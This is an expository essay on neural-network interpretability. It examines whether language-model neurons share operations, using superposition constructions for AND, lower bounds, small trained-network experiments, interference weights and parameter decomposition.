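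Researchers had usually labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, instead examined what each neuron adds to the output. This is fairly simple because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. To interpret these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that uses a direction's average effect on later layers to estimate which concepts it stands for. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

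In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic from its inputs alone, but it makes the same contribution each time. The 1% figure depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated. It also relies on the J-lens, and Anthropic has reported that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the averages behind that lens.

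### Shared neurons and shared channels

Whether the "John" neuron is shared depends on how we describe what it does. We can say it has one operation, promoting "John", or that two operations share it, recalling the program's name and recalling the Gospel's author. The same is true of the say-a-capital neuron, which takes part in questions about many states. This kind of sharing does little harm to localization, because the neuron does the same thing each time, like an enzyme that catalyses one reaction in several pathways. Sharing would be more of a problem if we could understand a neuron's effect on one task only by knowing which other tasks involved it at that moment.

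A network can spread one operation over many neurons without mixing separate operations in the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Spreading an operation this way still makes ablation harder to interpret, since the remaining neurons may compensate for a missing one.

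If the late-2026 estimates are roughly right, the operations in large language models share neurons less than the superposition picture implied, and localization is more promising than it looked. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons. If so, features and neurons may often be much the same components.

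Features could still overlap in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression there but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs it much more and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B show how much greater the need is. Its roughly 459,000 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The bound given earlier for overlapping directions implies that the typical overlap between two neurons' output vectors is at least about 0.016. That is tiny for a single pair, but if 1,000 other neurons were equally active, with overlaps of that size and random signs, their combined interference would be about half as strong as the signal from the neuron being read.

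On this view, the neurons are better candidates for the parts that perform operations, and the overlapping features in the residual stream are more like signals that pass between them. Signals that share a channel can still come from separate operations, provided the neurons that receive each signal can filter out interference from the others. Nobody has yet shown that neurons can do this across a whole language model.

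## A network that computes more AND operations than it has neurons

The studies from late 2026 suggest that most neurons in a large language model have one main function. If so, features may mostly share the channels between neurons rather than the neurons. But a network can also use the same neurons for different operations. Small networks show how this works, because anyone can check all their weights.

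The usual example is the logical operation AND, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 only when both are 1. A single ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the inputs. A network that uses a separate neuron for each pair of m inputs needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 55 for eleven inputs and 499,500 for a thousand. If only a few inputs are 1 at a time, a network can compute the same ANDs with far fewer neurons.

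### Eleven neurons and 55 pairs

The following network, made for this text as an illustration, has eleven inputs, numbered 0 to 10, and eleven neurons. The first neuron reads inputs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Each later neuron reads the previous neuron's inputs shifted up by one, with 0 following 10, so the second neuron reads inputs 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Every neuron adds up its five inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. When at most two of the eleven inputs are on, a neuron therefore outputs 1 if two of its own inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

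Mathematicians call this pattern a biplane. Any two inputs share exactly two neurons, and any two neurons share exactly two inputs, so each of the 55 pairs of inputs has its own pair of neurons. To read the AND of two inputs, we average their two neurons and call the AND true if the average is above 3/4.

The table shows this readout for inputs 1 and 3.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron reading 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 | Neuron reading 1, 2, 3, 7, 10 | Average | Answer for "1 AND 3" |
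|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True, correctly |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | False, correctly |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | True, wrongly |

When exactly two inputs are on, only their two neurons fire. The readout for that pair gives 1. Of the other 54 readouts, 18 use one of the two active neurons and give 1/2, and the other 36 give 0, so all 55 answers are right. They are also right when one input or none is on, because no neuron fires.

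The network stops working when three inputs are on. Any three active inputs, not just the three in the table's last row, produce either 10 or 12 false ANDs in addition to the three true ones. Like superposition in storage, this way of sharing neurons depends on sparsity.

### Removing pieces of the network

Suppose inputs 1 and 3 are on and an experimenter silences the two neurons they have in common. The AND of 1 and 3 disappears, and no other answer changes because the others were already false. On this evidence, the two neurons look like a component that computes only the AND of 1 and 3.

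The result differs if the experimenter permanently deletes a neuron and then tests every pair of inputs. The table shows how many ANDs stop working after each kind of deletion.

| What the experimenter deletes | ANDs that stop working |
|---|---|
| Both neurons that read inputs 1 and 3 | 19 |
| The first neuron | 10 |
| The connection from input 1 to the first neuron | 4 |
| The readout for inputs 1 and 3 | 1 |

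The first neuron reads five inputs, which form ten pairs, and the ANDs of all ten pairs depend on it. The connection from input 1 to that neuron matters for the four ANDs that pair input 1 with 3, 4, 5 or 9. Only the readout, the last step of the computation, is specific to a single AND.

Ablating shared neurons on one input can make them look dedicated to a single computation, because it doesn't show which other computations use them on other inputs. Finding those requires repeating the ablation on other inputs. This is easy when there are only eleven, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which inputs to try.

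Deleting a neuron also doesn't destroy all the information about the ANDs that depended on it. With the first neuron deleted, turning on inputs 1 and 3 makes only one neuron fire, the one that reads inputs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10. Turning on any other pair of this neuron's inputs makes a second neuron fire too. A new readout could restore the AND of inputs 1 and 3 by taking this neuron's output and subtracting the outputs of the other nine. The ablation shows that the original readout needed the first neuron, but another readout might not need it.

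### The thresholds also compute

This example shows how operations can share neurons, but it doesn't show that sharing saves anything. It uses 55 thresholds as well as eleven neurons, and a threshold is itself a nonlinear operation. The thresholds could even compute the ANDs without the neurons. If we add inputs 1 and 3 directly and check whether the total is above 1.5, we get the correct AND of those two inputs, however many others are on.

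To show a saving, the readout should be a plain weighted sum, with no threshold. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can't approximate AND very well. With all other inputs off, let z be the readout, including any constant. Then

z(both on) + z(both off) = z(only the first on) + z(only the second on)

because each side counts each input once. With perfect answers, the left side would be 1 and the right side 0. The four errors have to make up the difference, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

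A similar argument shows that any weighted sum of the eleven neurons' outputs is also wrong by at least 1/4 for some pair of active inputs. The neurons are useful only if a weighted sum of their outputs can have errors well below 1/4, which requires a larger network.

### A random network for any number of inputs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to build a network that computes more AND operations than it has neurons. In their task, universal AND, the network must make the AND of every pair of m inputs readable when at most s inputs are on. For each pair, a weighted sum must be within ε of the right answer on every allowed input.

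The construction connects each input to each of d neurons at random, with probability p = log²m/√d. Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a constant of −1, as in the small example. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages all the neurons connected to both.

On average, pd = √d·log²m neurons read any given input, and p²d = log⁴m read any given pair, a number that doesn't depend on d. The chance that one of those neurons also reads a given third input is p, which falls as d grows, so a wider network has less interference in the neurons for each pair.

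The error depends on how many of the pair's two inputs are on. In a made-up case with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, a connection probability of 0.05 and three inputs on, a pair of inputs shares about 25 neurons. The table gives the average error of the readout, where n is the number of active inputs outside the pair that connect to a neuron.

| Inputs of the pair that are on | Output of each neuron in the average | Average error |
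|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + n | 0.05 |
| One | n | 0.10 |
| Neither | n − 1, or 0 if n is 0 | 0.007 |

All the errors are positive, because no connection has a negative weight. The error is smallest when neither input is on, since a neuron then fires only if at least two of its other inputs are on. The average errors are well below 1/4, although the network has only one neuron for every 50 ANDs.

But these are only averages, and some pairs will have fewer neurons in common or more interference than others. Hänni and colleagues bound the error for every pair and every allowed input. The bound is a multiple of s²·log²m/√d when one or both of the pair's inputs are on, and a multiple of s³·log⁴m/d when neither is. For a fixed s, they combine these into an overall bound of order log⁴m/√d. To keep this below ε, d has to be of order log⁸m/ε². The number of pairs grows as m², while the number of neurons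 needed grows only as a power of log m, so for large enough m there are far more pairs than neurons.

However, "large enough" may mean very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million. A million inputs form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so before we divide by ε², the formula gives about a twentieth as many neurons as pairs. With an error tolerance of 0.1, it gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as one neuron per AND. Natural logarithms would make the figure about 19 times smaller, but the theorem doesn't specify such constant factors, so it shows how the required width grows without giving a usable estimate for a network of realistic size. The made-up case suggests that typical errors become small at much lower widths than the guarantee requires.

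The same idea works for other operations. For the AND of n inputs, the constant becomes −(n − 1) and the connections have to be denser. XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, equals x + y − 2(x AND y), so a layer that makes the inputs and their ANDs readable also makes XOR readable.

None of this shows that training would produce such a network. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND, and the networks learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output.

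### When the inputs already overlap

In the constructions so far, the network receives each input separately. In a language model, features are more likely to arrive as overlapping directions in the residual stream. Hänni and colleagues therefore estimate each input with a readout along its direction, then feed the estimates into the random network. Both steps are weighted sums, so the researchers can multiply the two sets of weights together and still use a single layer.

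Their theorem gives a width of about √m/ε² for this case, ignoring powers of log m. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) instead. For a million inputs, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000. Both are far below the number of pairs, though the ignored log factors could again be large.

Combining the weights makes it harder to isolate one input's contribution. In the eleven-neuron network, an experimenter could cut the connection from input 1 to the first neuron. The combined network has no such connection, because each weight links a neuron to one coordinate of the incoming state and is a sum of contributions from all the inputs that the neuron reads. To remove one input's contribution, the experimenter would have to adjust many of the neuron's weights by amounts that depend on that input's direction.

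### ANDs in a network with random weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that the weights don't have to be designed, because every pairwise AND can be read from a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no constants. For each pair, the readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

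Four neurons are enough to see why this works. Suppose their weights on two inputs are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two weights have the same sign in the first two neurons and opposite signs in the last two.

| Inputs that are on | Outputs of the four neurons | First two minus last two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
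| Both | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

Halving the last column gives exactly AND. A wide random layer has many neurons of each kind for every pair of inputs, and averaging over them reduces the interference from other inputs. For a fixed number of active inputs, the error falls as 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues extend the result to inputs in superposition, where m can be as large as any fixed power of d.

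This is a problem for anyone who treats a readable value as evidence that the network computes it for some purpose. In a random network, the AND of two inputs reliably appears in the right readout whenever both are on, so it does well on the top-down half of mutual manipulability. But no later layer uses the AND, so changing it in a bottom-up experiment would not change the network's behaviour. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 report that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. They also think it is a reason to be cautious about how many SAE features a model actually uses.

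The theorem is limited as evidence about probes because its readouts are constructed with knowledge of the weights. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find these readouts. Still, random networks are as useful a control for probes as they were for SAE descriptions.

### Correcting errors between layers

A deep network would have to use the ANDs from one layer as inputs to the next, so small errors could build up. For example, if each layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after five layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with a correction layer.

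The correction layer estimates every feature and writes each active one into a small random set of neurons, as +1 in some and −1 in others. It then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Two ReLUs can perform one step of this rounding:

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This gives 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. Rounding can fail if the noise in a neuron's total exceeds 1/3, or if several active features land in the same neuron and push its total outside the range.

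The first kind of failure limits how many features the layer can handle. For a fixed number of active features, each neuron combines about m/√d estimates, each with an error of about 1/√d and a random sign. Together these errors produce noise of about √m/d^(3/4), so m must stay below about d^(3/2) to keep the noise small. On this basis, Hänni and colleagues state that a network of width about m^(2/3)·s² can compute a logical circuit with m operations in each layer. The network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less secure than the one for a single layer.

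There is weak evidence that trained networks do something similar. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 in which small changes to the model's activations barely affected its output, as one would expect if later layers corrected them. If language models do correct errors, a small intervention on a feature may have no effect even when the model uses that feature. This might partly explain why the Eiffel Tower direction did so little in Llama at normal strengths, although that experiment didn't test for it.

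### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

The earlier limit of about d²/log d computed outputs comes from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). It means that, under assumptions explained below, a network needs at least a constant multiple of √(m′·log m′) neurons to compute m′ new features. Storing them takes only a constant multiple of log m′ neurons.

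Their proof is based on how much information the network's parameters must hold. If one network design can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, its parameters must determine which ANDs it computes and in what order. Even a fixed set of ANDs has m′! possible orders, and each needs a different parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits.

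A layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights. A network with four such layers and 8 bits per weight can hold 32d² bits, so d must be at least about 760 to compute a million outputs. But storing a million features may take only a modest multiple of 20 neurons, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The choice of four layers and 8 bits is arbitrary, but the gap widens as the number of outputs grows.

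The gap remains even for a network that gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half, because the bound still holds with a smaller constant. Adler and Shavit use one test input for each AND on the list, with only that AND's two inputs on. If they had instead used every possible pair of active inputs, and the list contained only a small share of those pairs, a network that always answered 0 would be right most of the time.

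The bound applies to a design that can perform a whole family of tasks, and a network built for one task may be much smaller. The bound also assumes that the outputs come in a specified order. If the order doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit's bound for networks that can make errors falls from a multiple of m′·log m′ bits to a multiple of m′. To convert bits to neurons, Adler and Shavit also assume a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

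These assumptions explain how universal AND can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow. For inputs in superposition, Hänni and colleagues need a width of about √m to compute about m²/2 outputs, while Adler and Shavit's bound would require a width of order m or more for that many outputs. But universal AND is a single task that always includes every pair, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The readouts specify which output is which, and they don't count toward the width. In the eleven-neuron network, the readout for each of the 55 answers specifies which two neurons to average.

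Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their lower bound. When at most two inputs are on, it computes any list of m′ ANDs exactly, with a width of order √m′·log m′ and a fixed number of layers. The abstract gives a slightly smaller width, √(m′·log m′), but the paper's proof is for the larger one.

With d neurons, this construction can therefore compute nearly d² outputs, compared with about d^(3/2) operations per layer in the deep network of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic figure to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact answers alone can't explain the difference, because a weighted sum with an error below 1/2 also gives exact answers after thresholding. They point instead to differences in the tasks and in the resources counted. This seems right, since the two constructions also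 differ in which inputs they are guaranteed to handle.

The construction needs a much wider network when more inputs are active. For v active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order v·2^v·log m. At v = 10, v·2^v is 10,240. The SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 active latents per token, and at v = 300, v·2^v exceeds 10^92. The lower bound doesn't depend on this construction, but the result that a matching network exists is only useful for very sparse features.

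### What else to count

The eleven-neuron example used a separate threshold for every AND. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in general in *The Ball and the Box*. They store m features in a single vector, with k of them active, and give each AND its own threshold unit that reads from the vector. When log k is small compared with log m, the vector needs about 2 to 16 times k·log m dimensions, depending on the threshold and on what counts as success. For a million features with ten active, their more detailed formulas give roughly 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, though these formulas are exact only in the limit of large k.

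The vector is narrow, but the network also needs about 5 × 10¹¹ threshold units, one for each pair. These results therefore show that many separate operations can read from one narrow vector, which is closer to the idea of a residual stream as a shared channel. They don't show that a few neurons can compute many ANDs.

Even when each AND has its own threshold, the errors are not independent. If interference makes one inactive feature look active, many of the ANDs that include it can fail together. Li and colleagues find that it can therefore take more dimensions to bring the expected number of errors toward zero than to make all the answers correct with high probability, because a rare failure can produce enough errors at once to keep the average high. An ablation that disables several ANDs together might therefore reveal a shared input rather than a shared operation.

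### Two ways to share neurons

Adler and Shavit's network shares its neurons in two ways, depending on how many ANDs an input takes part in. An input that takes part in many ANDs gets a random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an input channel, and uses it for all of them. Each AND uses the neurons that are in both of its inputs' channels. The eleven-neuron network also works this way, though its sets follow a regular pattern.

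The network uses output channels for inputs that take part in few ANDs. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in the set. The sets overlap, so a neuron can serve several ANDs, but a connection from an input to a neuron usually serves only one, whereas every connection in the eleven-neuron network serves four. Output channels should therefore make it easier to remove one AND without damaging others. Adler and colleagues later reported finding output channels in small trained networks.

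But the separate connections exist only during construction. Because the network's inputs are in superposition, Adler and Shavit multiply the matrix that contains the channels by the matrix that estimates the inputs, and the finished network contains only the product. Someone with only the finished weights would have to work out how to separate the two matrices before they could identify the channel for a single AND.

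## A trained network with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute

The networks in the last section share neurons because someone chose their weights. Training might not find such weights. Several groups have looked for shared computation in small trained networks, and the most disputed of these networks has 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute.

### One neuron corrects another

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, weighting errors on some inputs more heavily than others. When each input was active 30% of the time, each neuron helped compute the absolute value of only one input. At 10%, a few neurons did this for more than one input, and at 0.1%, all of them did it for many.

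In between, some neurons formed the correcting pairs mentioned earlier. For example, suppose the first neuron of a pair computes ReLU(2x − y/2). It adds half its output to the estimate of |x| and twice its output to the estimate of |y|. This handles positive x and negative y, and other neurons handle the opposite signs. But a positive x also adds 4x to the estimate of |y|. The second neuron cancels this by subtracting, say, 5x whenever x is positive, and the final ReLU sets any negative total to zero.

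| x | y | First neuron | Estimate of \|x\| | Estimate of \|y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 5, so 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 − 5, so 0 |

The first row is right and the second is nearly right. In the third, |y| disappears, which does little harm if x and y are rarely active together. Someone who studied only the second neuron would find that it responds to x and lowers |y|, although x and y are unrelated. Its behavior makes sense only when considered together with the neuron whose error it cancels.

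### Shared codes with neurons to spare

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit asked whether training finds output channels like the ones Adler and Shavit had designed. One of their networks had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The output had to be true when at least one of eight ANDs was true, and each input belonged to exactly one AND.

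The two inputs of an AND had almost identical weights on the neurons that push the output up. Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 took part in four ANDs. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different ANDs and had only neurons 0 and 4 in common, so together they produced a weaker signal, which another neuron offset. The pattern was regular enough for the researchers to read the formula from the weights. For each input, they picked the other input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own, ignoring signs. In networks with enough training data, this identified nearly every pair.

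However, a network with 16 neurons can compute eight ANDs without sharing neurons between them. Adler and colleagues suggest that training settles on overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes without overlap. In harder tasks, where each AND had four inputs, errors began to build up when there were about as many ANDs as neurons, and the researchers say that they did not really achieve superposition. Shared neurons are therefore weak evidence of computation in superposition. A network that did well on all its functions despite having fewer neurons than functions would be better evidence.

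### A hidden term in the task

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. They wanted a test case for a method of splitting up a network's weights. They trained the network to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, with active inputs taking values between −1 and 1.

The naive solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored input causes no error when it is negative, because its ReLU is zero, and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average error is therefore 1/6 for each ignored input when active, and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100 inputs. The trained network had a lower error and responded to all the inputs in much the same way, with several neurons contributing to each output.

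Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's wiring. Its inputs entered a 1,000-dimensional residual stream as random directions, and the stream also carried them past the neurons to the output. The target was x + ReLU(x), so this shortcut should have supplied x and left only ReLU(x) to the neurons. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the shortcut delivered each input together with a faint mixture of the others. The neurons therefore had to fit

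ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M cancels the mixture.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks on this target directly, which let them vary M. Without M, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. With a random M, the advantage grew with the size of M's entries, up to about 0.03. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the loss went straight back to the naive level. So the network still needed M after training had found a good solution.

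They did not fully explain how the network uses M. A network they built from M alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained one. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, removing one term eliminated the whole advantage, which is strong evidence that the original result was not computation in superposition.

### Why squared error leaves out half the inputs

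When only one input is active, no network of this kind can beat the naive solution on the clean task, though one that shares its neurons can match it. Setting each input to 1 in turn gives 100 responses, which form the columns of a table. This table has a rank of at most 50 because every response is a combination of the same 50 output patterns, one for each neuron. The perfect table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and by a standard theorem, any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive solution achieves this minimum, with 50 errors of 1.

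Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, therefore changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, as well as removing the shortcut. Under squared error, an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so ignoring an input is penalized much more heavily relative to getting many outputs slightly wrong.

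Each input was active 2% of the time, so two were active on average. The researchers measured how unevenly the error was spread across inputs by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 when half the inputs have no error and the other half share the same error. Training on squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, and training on the fourth power of the error gave about 0.03. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 gave a similarly even result, over ten random seeds. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

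Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in this dispute, so a replication by other researchers is useful. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes networks with 50 to 400 neurons, and the loss made the same difference at every width. In the fourth-power networks with 50 neurons, a weighted sum of the neurons' values before the ReLU, with a threshold, can always detect any chosen input when up to four inputs are active. With random weights, the limit is three. With 400 neurons and 800 inputs, the limits are about ten and eight. Training makes the inputs more readable, but random weights already provide much of this readability.

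### The code that training found

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a fairly simple description of the fourth-power network. The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. Each input has large weights to between 5 and 7 neurons, which form its code, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When one input is positive and the others are off, the neurons in its code become active and the rest stay at zero. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

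The network's outputs are too small. When one input is active and positive, its output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The researchers attribute this to interference, because shrinking every output also shrinks the leakage into the inactive ones.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose every input has slope s. The limit on rank then implies that, for an input of 1, the squared leakage into the other 99 outputs averages at least s². If the leakage takes this minimum value and divides equally among those outputs, the total fourth-power error is

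(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

which is lowest at s ≈ 0.82. This ignores uneven leakage and inputs that are active together, but it comes very close to the observed slope. The same limit shows what the network gives up. At a slope of 0.81, its squared error on a single input of 1 averages at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the naive solution. It serves all 100 inputs by accepting many small errors on outputs that should be zero.

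### Moving a pattern and rebuilding the weights

To test whether the codes matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one input produces in its neurons to the neurons of another input with a code of the same length. For every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active and hardly at all on the small differences in how active they are. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge demo, this experiment used activity of normal strength. But it tested one pattern at a time, so it doesn't show how well the network separates two inputs that are active together.

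They also rebuilt the network using only three numbers: one weight shared by all connections within a code, another shared by all other connections, and a scale for the output weights. The table compares the rebuilt networks with the trained one.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codes with even sharing and little overlap | 1.12 |
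| Random codes, adjusted to reduce overlap | 1.36 |
| Random codes, not adjusted | 1.90 |
| Naive solution | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The three numbers don't include the codes, which take a table of 5,000 yes-or-no entries to write down. But the second row shows that the particular codes learned in training aren't special. Any assignment that shares the neurons evenly, with little overlap between codes, should do about as well.

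The remaining 13% is only partly explained. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation within the large group. But when the researchers fitted individual weights to a designed set of codes in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codes, those weights varied almost as much.

The code for one input does well on most of the philosophers' tests. The input activates it, and activating it produces the right output. The causal route is also clear, because the network has one layer of neurons and no shortcut around it. Researchers can predict the effect of moving the code, which they couldn't do for the bridge feature.

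Localization is harder because every neuron serves several functions. Silencing a single neuron would weaken 10 to 12 outputs. Silencing all the neurons in one input's code would remove that input's output, but those neurons also appear about 54 times in other inputs' codes. If two codes rarely share more than one neuron, roughly half of the other inputs would each lose a neuron from their code.

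Inputs can also interfere with one another through a shared neuron. A negative input should have no effect on any output, since its ReLU is zero. But if one input is 0.5 and another is −0.5, their contributions to a neuron in both codes roughly cancel, and the neuron stays inactive when it should be helping to compute the first input's function. An identifiable set of neurons computes each input's function, but how well they do so depends on which other inputs are active.

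### From 50 neurons to a language model

The 50-neuron network shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that training a language model does. The small network's inputs are independent, equally common and equally important, and the researchers knew all 100 functions in advance. No later layer uses the results. The outcome also depends on the loss, and the 50-neuron experiments used only powers of the error, whereas language models normally train on cross-entropy. The researchers also trained a network ten times larger, with 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs. Its errors were again fairly even, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

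In late-2026 audits of language models, Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in the models they studied have one main job, whereas a neuron in the fourth-power network has 10 to 12 jobs of similar strength. This network is therefore probably a poor guide to the typical neuron in a language model, though language models may still share neurons in some layers or for rare functions.

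Some indirect evidence supports the other side. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a side effect of computation in superposition. A network that computes this way has to correct errors between layers, so it should respond more to real features than to the mixtures that interference produces. They shifted a language model's internal state in a chosen direction at an early layer and measured the change at a late layer. Their candidate features included the average difference in internal state between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

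For random directions, an even mixture of two needed about as large a push as either one alone to produce a fixed amount of change. For directions from sentence pairs, the mixture typically needed a push about 5% larger, based on the median of the fitted curves. A similar difference appeared in six models, and a smaller one appeared for SAE latents in the one model where they were tested.

Error correction would produce this result, but the difference is small and could have other causes. Training may have made the models robust to small disturbances for unrelated reasons, or later layers may pull unusual states back towards familiar ones without using any fixed set of directions as features. In preliminary work, the researchers also found directions that scored highly on this test but did not otherwise behave like features.

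## Splitting a network's weights instead of its activations

Most of the methods so far look for parts in a network's activations. But the weights carry out the operations, so splitting the weights might be a better way to find out whether the operations are separable. The obvious way to do this is to find the features in two layers and read off the weight that connects each pair, though these weights can be misleading when the features overlap.

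### Connections that serve no purpose

The three features from the earlier example, A, B and C, have directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A neuron in the next layer has one weight for each of the plane's two dimensions. Its effective weight from a feature, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the dot product of those two weights with the feature's direction. Since the three directions add up to zero, the neuron's three virtual weights must too.

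Suppose the network would do best if this neuron responded to A with a weight of 1 and ignored B and C. Two weights can't achieve that. If the response to A has to be 1, the closest they can come is virtual weights of 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for A, B and C. But a neuron that B and C should inhibit could have the same virtual weights, so someone reading them can't tell whether the inhibition is useful or just a by-product of the overlap.

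Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they describe as very preliminary. These weights are real connections and can affect the output. For example, when A and B are both fully active, the neuron receives 1/2 instead of 1. But they don't improve the network's performance and often harm it. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run didn't predict those in the other. Ignoring small weights doesn't always separate the two kinds, because their sizes overlapped in a more complicated toy network.

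Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describes the same problem in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. It represents the connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs as about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01, but the model still had more useful virtual weights than parameters. Even after such pruning, a list of the connections between features may therefore be longer than the list of parameters it is meant to explain.

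Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs, like the one for Dallas and Austin, mainly to avoid interference weights. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it doesn't describe the whole network.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to describe the whole network without going through a list of features. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

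θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a full set of weights for the same network, though most of those weights may be zero. A few components should be enough to produce the network's output on any one input.

The matrix that writes the three overlapping features into the plane has three columns, one per feature, so we can split it into three matrices that each keep a single column. When only A is active, the network multiplies the other two columns by zero, so removing them changes nothing. Deleting A's column from the weights also leaves B and C intact, whereas deleting A's direction from the activations would damage them.

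Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They look for components that minimize three quantities:

- Faithfulness: ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖², the difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ)), the difference between the network's output on an input x and its output with weights κ, the sum of the k components that seem most important on that input.
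- Simplicity: Σ|λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, where the λ are the singular values of the active components' matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, so this penalty favours components that act along few of them.

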